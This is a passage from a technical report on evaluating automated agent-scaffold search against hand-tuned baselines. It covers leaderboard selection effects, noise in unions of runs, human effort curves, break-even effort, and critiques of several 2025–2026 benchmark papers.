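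To count these models, Singh and colleagues ran a program that collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. The team used answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta" to attribute 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 private variants then made one model public, which placed second.

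The count is good but not exact. The team attributed two of the 27 models to Meta from a single answer each, and could not identify the owners of another 14 private models. Models can also give misleading answers about their origin. Several experimental entries from LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, identified themselves as ChatGPT.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with different true scores and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single model would. (The paper's summary box gives about 100 points for 10 models, which is probably left over from an earlier version of the simulation.) They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

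LMArena disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that fresh votes soon reduce it to zero. It also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. They do, because each score had a margin of about 20 points, but a company that could publish the higher score would still benefit from the noise.

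The estimates of 50 and 11 points measure different things. At 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about $2.25 \times 6.3 \approx 14$ points too high, which is close to LMArena's 11. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case because they approximate $c_k$ as $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, which is too large when $k$ is small. For 20 variants, the approximation gives 2.45 instead of 1.87.

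The simulated gain of 50 points from 20 models implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about $50/1.87 \approx 27$ points. If the noise was again 6.3 points, about 3 of the 50 points come from luck and the other 47 from real differences between the models. LMArena makes the same distinction in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the first version of the simulation, and argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

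LMArena is probably right that luck plays a small part once a model has thousands of votes, but that doesn't make the comparison between companies fair. A company that tries 27 models on the leaderboard's own voters has done development work that a company with a single submission has not. The points gained from that work are real, and fresh votes won't remove them. In the terms used earlier for scaffolds, they are part of the gap $H(e_1) - H(e_0)$ between a tuned and an under-tuned competitor, not selection inflation.

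Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every private score and limit how many private models a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena replies that any company may test as many as the site has room for. It promised that if a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. That rule addresses lucky scores, but only full publication would show how much testing went into each entry. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

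### Tasks that some scaffold solves but the best one does not

Some researchers use the results of losing variants to argue that human design has missed something. Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all running on GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug repairs from the same source as SWE-bench Verified. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five. Hao and colleagues treat the difference of 37 as room for improvement over the best human design, and conclude that hand-built scaffolds "cap performance".

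Sengupta and Wang make a similar argument from a much larger gap. Their best hand-tuned configuration passed 17 of 89 tasks, but 81 were passed by at least one configuration. They use this 64-task gap to argue for automated search.

The trouble is that a union grows with every noisy run, even if nobody changes the scaffold. If a scaffold passes task $t$ with probability $p_t$, then $n$ independent runs will together pass an expected

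$$U_n = \sum_t \big[1 - (1 - p_t)^n\big]$$

tasks at least once. Suppose an unchanged scaffold passes each of 89 tasks with probability 0.17, or about 15 tasks per run. The chance that it fails a given task 20 times in a row is $0.83^{20} \approx 0.024$, so 20 runs would cover about 98% of the tasks. A researcher who mistook these runs for 20 different scaffolds would see a best score of perhaps 22 and a union of 87, and might conclude that good design could solve almost everything.

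Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the union smaller. The table compares three hypothetical scaffolds that each pass about 15 tasks per run.

| Chance of passing | Tasks covered by 1 run | By 5 runs | By 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 on all 89 tasks | 15 | 54 | 87 |
| 0.9 on 10 tasks, 0.2 on 30, zero on 49 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| Certain on 15 tasks, zero on 74 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

For a given average pass rate, runs cover the most tasks when all tasks are equally difficult, so 20 such runs could be expected to cover at most 98% of them. The codex-py tasks clearly differ in difficulty. If they didn't, rounds B and D would have had about two passed tasks in common, but they had 8 or 10. Repeated runs of one scaffold might therefore solve far fewer than 81 tasks, and some of the configurations may really have solved different tasks.

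Nobody can tell how much of the 81 is due to design, because Sengupta and Wang don't state how many runs went into the union. The four scores in their table of tuning rounds add up to only 57, so other runs must have contributed at least 24 tasks. They write that all headline figures come from gpt-5.4-nano, but they also mention a stronger reference model. If any runs with that model entered the union, the tasks they contributed would not be evidence about the scaffold.

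In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared reruns of the same agent with runs of different agents, using older agents on SWE-bench Lite. They ran three unchanged agents ten times each, and also combined the results of ten different agents with similar scores. In all four groups, the ten results together solved at least about 1.5 times as many issues as the average single result. The different agents together solved more issues than reruns of the same agent did, so differences in design explain part of the increase, but reruns alone also produce a large one.

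ReCreate's figures fit this pattern. The four weaker scaffolds each solved between 102 and 119 of the 184 issues, so the union is only 1.5 to 1.6 times the average of the five. Zhang and colleagues needed ten runs per agent, so the match isn't exact, but noise could still explain a good part of the gap.

Plausible run-to-run variation in a single scaffold could also produce a gap of nearly 37 issues. If the best scaffold always solved 110 issues and had an even chance of solving each of another 74, it would average 147 per run and solve about 182 at least once over five runs, nearly the whole union. The standard deviation of its score across runs would be 1.4 percentage points, slightly less than Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. The five scaffolds do differ in quality, because noise of that size can't explain a lead of at least 28 issues. But we can't tell from the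 union how many of the 37 issues the best scaffold could never have solved.

People designed all five scaffolds in ReCreate, so human designs solved all 184 issues in the union. Even with no noise, the union would therefore not show that human design caps performance. It shows that no single design in the group solved all 184, and an automated search might not find one that does.

A team could try to solve every issue that at least one of the five scaffolds solves by running them all, but it would need a way to pick the correct answer for each issue. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model that reviewed the proposed repairs and chose among them. The best agent in their open-source group solved 27.3% of the issues, and a perfect reviewer would have raised that to 54.3%. The language model raised it to 34.3%, which was about a quarter of the possible improvement.

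The missing control for a pool of five scaffolds is to run the best one five times on the same tasks and count the tasks solved in at least one run. If five runs on SWE-bench Lite solved 175 issues between them, for example, differences in design would account for at most 9 of ReCreate's 37 extra issues. The control would take 1,500 task runs, the same number as running each of the five scaffolds once.

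## Relating score to effort

An effort curve plots the hand-built scaffold's score $H(e)$ against the work $e$ put into it. Readers need this curve to tell whether more work would have changed the comparison, because counts of hours, iterations and variants only describe the work that was done. A results table normally gives one point on the curve.

### Drawing the curve

To measure more of the curve, researchers can proceed as follows:

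1. Several engineers build the scaffold separately, with the same model and development set, and log their hours.
2. After 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, each engineer saves the version she would submit if she had to stop then. This may be an older version than the one she is working on.
3. When everyone has finished, somebody scores all the saved versions on held-out tasks, several times each.
4. The researchers plot the median score at each point, along with the spread between engineers.

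The intervals double because early hours usually bring larger gains than late ones.

Scores from the builder's own tests can exaggerate progress badly. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, had language models build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. Claude Opus 4.8 used tests it had written to improve its agents, which gained an average of 16.9 points per build on those tests but only 3.2 on held-out tasks. The models' tests had a median of only 7.5 examples, so an engineer with 40 development tasks should overestimate her progress less.

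Researchers who want to track score against effort while the work continues need a third set of tasks, because any set that influences the work becomes a development set. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses such a split for automated search. On most of its benchmarks, 300 tasks guide the search, 150 are for audits, and another 300 test only the final selected scaffold.

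Here are invented results for five engineers who each build the bug-fixing agent, as percentages of 100 held-out tasks.

| Engineer | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 52 | 58 | 63 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| C | 38 | 47 | 55 | 59 |
| D | 44 | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| E | 30 | 41 | 52 | 60 |
| **Median** | **41** | **50** | **57** | **60** |

Producing this table takes 80 person-hours, or $12,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its 2025 trial, plus 2,000 task runs for one pass over every version. If results vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, the score from one pass over 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Averaging three passes would reduce that to 1.9.

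The plot should also give the number of engineers behind each point. If C and E had quit after 8 hours, the median at 16 hours would be 62 instead of 60, though nobody would have done better work. For AI agents, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) calculates the error band at each moment from the number of valid runs at that time. Its curves show the best score so far, which can never fall. For a hand-built scaffold, plotting the score of the version the engineer would have submitted at each point is better, since people sometimes make a scaffold worse without noticing.

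An engineer's score 4 hours into a 16-hour attempt may differ from the score in a separate 4-hour attempt. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked on machine learning problems under several time limits. The prompts were almost identical apart from the limit, yet the agent's scores at the same elapsed time varied significantly with the limit it was given. People probably behave the same way, since someone with two days can spend the first morning on logging. Researchers should therefore state what limit the engineers expected, and to support a claim about what people can do in 4 hours, they should give some engineers only 4 hours.

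### Break-even effort

The break-even effort is the number of hours at which people match the automated score $A$. With $\tilde H(e)$ as the median score of the engineers after $e$ hours,

$$e^* = \min\{\,e : \tilde H(e) \ge A\,\}$$

Suppose an automated search scores 59 on the same 100 tasks. The median is 57 after 8 hours and 60 after 16, so the break-even effort lies between 8 and 16 hours. Linear interpolation gives about 13 hours, but nobody measured scores between those two points, so the result should be reported as the range.

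Near the top of the curve, small errors in $A$ greatly change the estimated hours. If the search's score is uncertain by 3 points either way, people might match it in just under 8 hours (if it is 56) or fail to match it in 16 (if it is 62). A paper should report this range too.

If the median score never reaches $A$, the break-even effort is "more than 16 hours", not infinite. The paper should also report how far the median fell short and how many engineers reached $A$. Against an automated score of 66, for example, it could report "more than 16 hours; median 6 points short; none of five engineers reached it". Extending the curve to estimate the break-even effort is unreliable, because one new tool can raise a scaffold's score after days without improvement.

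A comparison based on the curve can also include the time people spent setting up the search. If they needed 5 hours for the seed scaffold and the meta-prompts, the search saved 3 to 11 hours of work. Alternatively, at an equal effort of 5 hours, the hand-built median is between 50 and 57, so the search leads by 2 to 9 points.

### The expected best of several random trials

There is a cheaper way to draw a curve when each trial is an independent random draw. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, wanted to know how good the best model would be after $n$ trials of random search, in which a program picks training settings at random. From the scores of trials that a team has already run, they estimate

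$$\hat E[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\Big[\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\Big]$$

where $V_n^*$ is the best of $n$ scores and $\hat P(V \le v)$ is the share of observed scores that are no higher than $v$. All $n$ draws fall at or below $v$ with probability $\hat P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that they all fall below $v$ leaves the probability that the best score is exactly $v$.

Take four trials that scored 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.53. For $n = 1$ each score has a weight of 1/4, and the estimate is their mean, 0.468. For $n = 2$ the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so

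$$\hat E[V_2^*] = \frac{1(0.40) + 3(0.45) + 5(0.49) + 7(0.53)}{16} = 0.494$$

For $n = 4$ the estimate is only 0.515, although the best of the four trials scored 0.53. The formula is based on drawing from the four scores with replacement, so there is a 32% chance that all four draws miss the best one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. Averaging the best score over every possible set of $n$ different trials also removes the bias.

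| Trials | Estimator of Dodge and colleagues | Average over sets of different trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.507 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.515 | 0.530 |

The ranking of two methods on such curves can change with the budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials for each of two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression had the higher expected score with a budget of fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. The curves also show the budget needed to reach a given score, such as about 16 trials for the network to reach an accuracy of 0.395. Finding that budget is the same calculation as break-even effort, in trials instead of hours.

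The formula assumes that trials are independent, but in hand tuning each trial depends on the last. In the earlier example, the engineer's versions scored 18, 22, 21 and 27 out of 40. The estimator ignores the order and predicts 22 after one trial, but her first version scored 18, and she could not have started with the version that scored 27. The estimate would be the same if she had started at 27 and made the agent steadily worse. Dodge and colleagues restrict their method to independent draws and call manual search the least reproducible kind because different people make different decisions.

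The formula still has uses for hand-built scaffolds. An engineer can fix the design and randomly draw settings such as the retry limit and the length of error output. Whole attempts by different engineers are also independent if the engineers don't talk to each other. In the invented table, the best of three engineers would score 62.4 after 16 hours, averaged over all sets of three, compared with the median of 60. The scores are still noisy, so picking the highest overstates the result somewhat unless somebody scores the winner again.

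### Curves measured on people

Measured curves of human score against effort are rare, and the clearest one is for work other than building scaffolds. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI agents to reproduce the results of machine learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. They recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked part-time, could use AI assistants, and recorded their hours on timesheets. The team graded snapshots of the participants' work at various points.

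For comparison, the team ran OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, for 36 hours and graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The model led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook it after about 24 hours. The result is out of date as evidence about AI, but it shows that a single checkpoint can mislead, since o1 would have won a comparison that stopped at 6 hours.

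These hours were measured, but they aren't quite person-hours because they include time when a participant's experiments ran overnight. The human curve also shows the best of three attempts, and after the first week only the leading attempt on each paper continued. So a typical participant would have needed more than 24 hours to overtake the model, or might never have done so.

Starace and colleagues note the same pattern in RE-Bench, METR's earlier set of seven research engineering tasks. One of those tasks is much closer to this report's subject, since it involves building a scaffold that solves programming problems in Rust.

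In *AppSci-Bench*, two participants attempted to build an agent for each of seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours and help from Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared the resulting agents with ones that Opus 4.8 had built alone. The paper doesn't report how long anyone worked, and it scores only the finished agents, so there is one point per person and no curve of score against effort.

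| Task | Weaker person | Stronger person | Built by Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer call records | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer database questions | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| **Average** | **0.49** | **0.66** | **0.54** |

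Two people with the same limit and the same assistant scored 17 points apart on average. If a study used only the weaker person's score for each task, the automated builder would win by 4 points, but it would lose by 12 if the study used only the stronger person's. Some of that spread is noise, and each automated score is an average of three successful builds, while each human score comes from a single attempt. Even so, a baseline built by one engineer is weak evidence of what engineers can do.

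The better of two engineers beat the automated builder on six of the seven tasks. If the engineers kept to the four-hour limit, the better one therefore reached break-even in under four hours on those six. Opus 4.8 was much faster, with a median build time of about 13 minutes.

### Comparisons that lack the human hours

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong human reference score but not the effort behind it. Nine models each tried to improve a minimal scaffold that could only run shell commands and submit an answer. They had 160 development tasks and up to 20 iterations and 48 hours. The finished scaffolds then ran on 448 held-out tasks, all with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

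The hand-built baseline uses a different existing framework for each kind of task: MiroFlow for web research, Stirrup for office work, and, for general tasks, the framework that comes with the Claw-Eval benchmark. It scored 47.5, compared with 29.7 for the minimal scaffold and 46.3 for the best automated result, from GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper neither measures nor estimates the hours people spent building the three frameworks, which could amount to weeks or years, so the scores don't show how much human effort it takes to match the automated result.

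The 1.2-point gap is too small to show whether the automated or hand-built scaffolds are better. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and three evaluations of identical code in one search differed by up to 2.2 points on the development tasks. The automated scaffolds' win on general tasks, which Huang and colleagues describe as a milestone, is a difference of two passes on 64 tasks (38 against 36, or 59.4% against 56.3%).

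The choice of tasks may also favour the search. To find tasks where a better scaffold improves the score, the team ran 12 automatically designed scaffolds on 2,329 candidates and mostly kept those on which the better scaffolds did better. The team used no hand-built scaffolds in this filtering. Four models had designed the 12 scaffolds, and three of those four took the top three places in the final ranking. They may be the strongest models, but the filter could also have kept tasks that suit their style of design.

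*Evo-Bench* is more informative about how an automated search levels off. The paper traces three of the weaker searches on the development tasks:

| Model doing the search | Best score | Score of the version it submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 (iteration 10) | 45.4 (iteration 18) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.5 (iteration 3) | 42.6 (iteration 15) |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 45.9 (iteration 13) | 45.9 (iteration 13) |

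DeepSeek-V4-Pro peaked in its third iteration, spent most of its later iterations adjusting prompts and filters, and stopped with five unused. Qwen3.6-27B broke its scaffold in iteration 15, when a faulty checking step crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and never fully recovered. Some of the apparent decline is because the peak scores were partly luck. But only Kimi-K2.7-Code went back to its best version, as any engineer who saves checkpoints should.

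These plateaus don't show that higher scores on these tasks were impossible. When Huang and colleagues raised the budget of two other models from 24 to 36 and then 48 hours, with more iterations to match, both models' final scores rose each time.

*Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* (CVPR 2026) compares code written by AI agents with code written by experts to prepare images for three existing tools and clean up the results. The tools are Polaris, which finds spots in cell images, Cellpose, which outlines cells, and MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images. The paper's supplement infers the experts' effort from Git history.

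The evidence of effort for Polaris, Cellpose and MedSAM does not measure hours worked. For one Polaris function, the supplement describes 12 commits between 29 May and 15 September 2021 as an evolution over 6 months, but those dates are three and a half months apart. The 12 commits could represent a few days of work or several hundred hours. The Cellpose history covers more than three years, but the same people were also developing the model itself during that time. MedSAM had no usable history, so the supplement cites 255 lines of code as a sign of significant investment.

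Professionals' estimates of working time can be wrong even for short, well-defined tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, had experts estimate how long tasks would take and then had other experts carry out 96 of them. For those 96, the estimates averaged 1.70 hours, 24% above the actual average of 1.37. (The paper gives 33%, apparently because it used the average estimate for the whole benchmark.) Effort estimates inferred from commit dates years later are likely to be much less accurate.

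A larger problem is that the Cellpose developers wrote code for many users and many kinds of images, while the agents could tune theirs on 100 images from the same collection as the test images. A project can therefore have a long history even if its developers spent very little effort on the task in the comparison, as with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench. The agents' code was evidently useful, since some of it went into one tool's official codebase. But the study can't show how many hours an expert would need to match it on the same images.

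### Deciding that a baseline is tuned enough

A baseline is tuned enough when more work of the same kind would not change the conclusion. A flat stretch of the effort curve suggests this, but a statistically insignificant gain does not show that the curve is flat. In the invented table, the five engineers gained 5, 1, 4, 0 and 8 points between 8 and 16 hours. The average gain is 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 7.6, so the data are as compatible with a gain of 7 points as with no gain. A better test is to choose a margin beforehand, say 3 points, and call the curve flat only if the whole interval lies below it. Here the interval extends above 3 points, so either the baselines need more hours of tuning or the study needs more engineers.

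Scores can also stop rising with effort because the development tests are too easy. This happened in *AppSci-Bench*, where 86 of 132 automated builds reached a near-perfect score on their own tests, after an average of 2.5 rounds of testing, while many did poorly on held-out tasks. An engineer whose agent passes 39 of 40 development tasks needs harder tasks before she can tell whether she has finished.

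Sometimes a designer stops making progress on a scaffold that could still be improved. In *Evo-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never got past 46.5, but Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 with the same starting scaffold and development tasks. The entrapment expert in *The Prompt Report* wrote four prompts in a row without beating his best score, and the next one scored highest of all. A low score after a short attempt is even weaker evidence that a scaffold can't be improved. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents write training tasks for other models, one agent's average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit went from 45 minutes to 3 hours. The longer limit let it test its drafts and adjust their difficulty.

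If engineers who worked separately reach similar scores, it is less likely that any of them missed an easy improvement. In the invented table, their scores lie within 15 points of each other after 2 hours and within 6 after 16 hours. Engineers can still all miss the same improvement, especially if they have read the same papers or sit in the same office, so it helps to recruit people with different backgrounds. A team can also check for easy improvements as Kumar and colleagues did, by letting a model revise the frozen scaffold, though the team should score the revision on fresh tasks.

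Finally, before anyone sees the automated score, the team should write down when work on the baseline will stop. The invented engineers' median score trails the automated score of 59 by 18 points after 2 hours, 9 after 4, and 2 after 8, then leads by 1 after 16. Without a fixed stopping point, a team could truthfully publish any of these results.

A rule could read: "Three engineers work separately for at least 8 hours each. We then double the hours until a doubling adds less than 3 points on the audit tasks, with the whole confidence interval below 3, or until each engineer has worked 32 hours." With only three engineers the interval will be wide, so many teams will reach the limit before they can show that more hours no longer help much. They should then report that the baseline may still be improving, and treat their measured gain over it as an upper estimate of the gain over a well-tuned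 scaffold.

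## Judging a published comparison and reporting effort

Readers of a published comparison can usually estimate how much a reported gain depends on a weak baseline, even though they can't put more hours into that baseline or change its stopping rule. A short effort statement in the paper would supply most of what they can't work out themselves.

### Six checks, in order

1. Find out where each baseline score comes from. The authors may have copied it from a leaderboard, rerun an older scaffold on a newer model, or built the scaffold themselves. A copied score may belong to a different model, task version or time limit. A rerun scaffold may contain prompts that suited the older model. Authors who build the baseline themselves usually want their other system to win.
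2. Check whether the baseline's designers could use the development set. A search that has read 150 transcripts has an advantage over a person who worked from the benchmark's description.
3. Count the variants each side tried, and check whether the final scores come from held-out tasks.
4. Compare the inference budgets, meaning the attempts, model calls and tokens that each scaffold spends on a task.
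5. Look up the best public scaffold's score $B$ with the same model on the same tasks, because the gain over a well-tuned baseline is at most $A - B$.
6. Calculate how far the baseline would have to rise to erase the gain, in points and in tasks. Then compare that distance with what tuning has achieved elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues, for example, gained 9 points on average by tuning single prompts by hand.

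### The checks applied to ADIAS

*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that keeps a running list of an agent's recurring failures. It starts from an agent that makes a single model call and from the results of one web search for public information about the benchmark, such as its rules and common mistakes. In each of ten rounds, a diagnosing agent reads the latest runs and updates the list, which records each failure's severity, the repairs tried and whether the failure has gone away. A language model then chooses a few failures to work on and an earlier version of the agent to start from, and rewrites at most three of that version's components. The version with the best validation score goes on to the held-out test.

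The hand-built baseline, "Handcrafted", is a fixed ReAct-style agent with a memory of the current task. The other four baselines are automated searches: Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) and SkillOpt, which only rewrites a document of instructions. All scores below are with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark (test tasks) | Handcrafted | Best automated rival | ADIAS | Rise Handcrafted needs |
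|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, return requests (32) | 75.0 | 59.4 (DGM-H) | 81.3 | 6.3 |
| τ-Bench, all retail requests (115) | 68.7 | 67.8 (AHE) | 81.7 | 13.0 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks (134) | 70.9 | 78.4 (AHE) | 94.0 | 23.1 |
| TextCraft, crafting game (100) | 38.0 | 76.0 (DGM-H) | 91.0 | 53.0 |
| WebShop, online shopping (50) | 39.1 | 57.5 (DGM-H) | 69.4 | 30.3 |
| ScienceWorld, experiments (102) | 38.1 | 50.9 (DGM-H) | 56.3 | 18.2 |

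Jiang and colleagues ran every baseline themselves with the same task splits, interfaces and scoring scripts, which avoids the usual problems with scores copied from other papers. They don't report who wrote the Handcrafted agent or whether that person adapted existing code.

The results on return requests suggest that nobody debugged the Handcrafted agent on every model. It passes between 72% and 84% of these tasks with three models but only 15.6% with a fourth, Hy3-Preview. Scaffolds from Meta-Harness, AHE and DGM-H pass 69% to 78% with Hy3-Preview. The most likely explanation is a technical mismatch, such as replies in a format that the agent's code can't read, which an engineer would probably notice after opening a few failed runs. This score lowers Handcrafted's average over four models to 61.7, below AHE and DGM-H at 68.0. On the other three, Handcrafted averages 77.1, more than 11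 points above every automated rival except ADIAS, which leads it by 9.4 points instead of 24.2.

The automated searches for return requests could learn from 55 training tasks and compare versions on 15 validation tasks. The paper does not state whether the Handcrafted agent's designer saw any of them. Access to such tasks could matter a great deal on TextCraft. A weakened version of ADIAS, which the team ran to test the value of the failure list, never detected that its agent was writing "get quartz" where the game expects "get 1 quartz". If the Handcrafted agent makes the same mistake, a person reading failed runs could have fixed it in minutes, which would narrow the 53-point gap. Jiang and colleagues don't report why the Handcrafted agent fails.

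They also don't report whether the designer or the rival searches received the information that ADIAS got from the web. Without that information, ADIAS scores 75.0 on return requests, the same as Handcrafted, and drops from 91 to 61 on TextCraft, well below DGM-H.

Each automated search produced ten new versions, while the number of Handcrafted variants is unknown. The final scores come from held-out tasks, so choosing the best version does not inflate them, but they are noisy. Rerunning the frozen agents on return requests changed DGM-H's score by five tasks out of 32 and Handcrafted's by two. ADIAS passed 26 tasks both times, while Handcrafted passed 24 and then 22. On the full retail set, ADIAS leads Handcrafted by 15 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 25.

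The inference budgets only partly match. Every agent can take at most 30 steps per task, and the paper's efficiency figures (score divided by average steps) imply that ADIAS took fewer steps than Handcrafted on every benchmark except ScienceWorld. ADIAS averaged about 10 steps to Handcrafted's 25 on TextCraft, and about 14 to 12 on ScienceWorld. But an agent can call the model several times before each step, and the paper doesn't report calls or tokens per task. Jiang and colleagues leave out these tokens because they depend on how the designed agents behave. That is reasonable for comparing the resources used by different searches, but it doesn't show whether the finished ADIAS agent wins partly because it uses more tokens.

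The paper includes no score from a leading public scaffold. The ALFWorld and TextCraft test sets are official, so other teams may have published scores on them. A fair $B$ would also have to come from a run that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the 30-step limit. The team selected the return-request subset itself.

On return requests, the Handcrafted agent would erase ADIAS's first-run lead by solving two more tasks, which ordinary prompt tuning could plausibly achieve. ADIAS's 13-point lead on the full retail set is larger than the average gain Kumar and colleagues got from tuning prompts, but smaller than the 17 points they gained from building full workflows. The other gaps are larger, and modest tuning would close them only if it uncovered a serious defect. ADIAS very probably beats the existing Handcrafted agent on most of these benchmarks, but the paper can't show that it beats what the same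 designer would have built with the training tasks and a few days.

The automated baselines deserve the same suspicion. SkillOpt passed none of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a memory, which SkillOpt can't add. They could have started it from the Handcrafted agent, which has a memory and passes 95 of the tasks.

### Giving both sides the same budget

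Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether an automated search, AHE, does better than letting the original scaffold try again. They gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the same starting scaffold, which has a single command-line tool. They switched off the part of AHE that looks for benchmark-specific scaffolds elsewhere, so that any gain would come from the feedback.

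The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the middle column, the agent has to choose or improve its answer by its own judgement, without test results. In the last column, the methods can use the tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

| Use of the budget | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
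| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Five versions of one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Five versions of a scaffold for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Repeated attempts with the untouched scaffold match or beat the search in both columns. Wang and colleagues also report a much wider gap with test results, 82.0 against 69.7, but that comparison is unfair to the search because the 82.0 counts the best of five attempts, while the 69.7 is the average of single attempts.

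A scaffold search may be a better investment than repeated attempts, because a team only has to search once, whereas making five attempts takes five times as much compute on every future task. Testing the finished scaffold on fresh tasks shows whether the improvement carries over. Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after the search.

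That result is weaker than it looks. If runs vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found, the difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a real gain of 6 points could have gone undetected. The search also had a budget of only five versions, compared with about 60 in a typical Meta-Harness run. The experiment still shows that a gain on the tasks used in the search is poor evidence of a better scaffold.

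The search did better on games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a strong hand-built scaffold, and let the agent revise its own scaffold while it played. With Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, which the abstract describes as an 80% improvement. But 43.3 is the score for VISTA with its memory updates disabled, which did no better than plain Claude Code (44.3). VISTA as designed scores 59.3, so the gain over the hand-built scaffold is 18.2 points, or 31%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the same correction reduces the gain from 17.1 points to 12.3. Wang and colleagues treat memory updates as part of the automated method, which is defensible, but the smaller figures better measure what the search adds to human design.

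### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, go further and estimate where a search's gain comes from. They run two extra scaffolds. One is the starting scaffold with as much inference as the finished one uses, for example through repeated attempts and a majority vote. Call its score $S^+$. The other is the finished scaffold after an analysing agent, with a person checking its decisions, has disabled every shortcut it can find that works only on this benchmark. Call its score $A^-$. With $S$ for the starting scaffold and $A$ for the finished one,

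$$A - S = \underbrace{(A - A^-)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(S^+ - S)}_{\text{extra inference}} + \underbrace{(A^- - S^+)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

On 48 bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified, Meta-Harness improved the scaffold of a small Qwen model by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. Three came from a warning against patches above a certain size, which the search had fitted to the short fixes in its own tasks. Three more came from extra inference, since the starting scaffold also gained three tasks when given three attempts instead of two. The remaining seven came from changes such as a message shown to the model when an edit has changed nothing.

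Ding and colleagues applied the split to 25 combinations of search method, benchmark and model, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra inference for 14%, leaving 32%. Some shortcuts may escape detection, so the overfitting share is a lower bound and the remainder is an upper bound on real improvement. Two scaffolds with a remainder of 100% did worse than the starting scaffold on held-out tasks.

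The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Overfitting averages 85% in the 13 combinations that use ALFWorld or LiveMath (a multiple-choice mathematics test) and 3% in the other eight. The 54% is therefore unsuitable as a standard discount for new papers.

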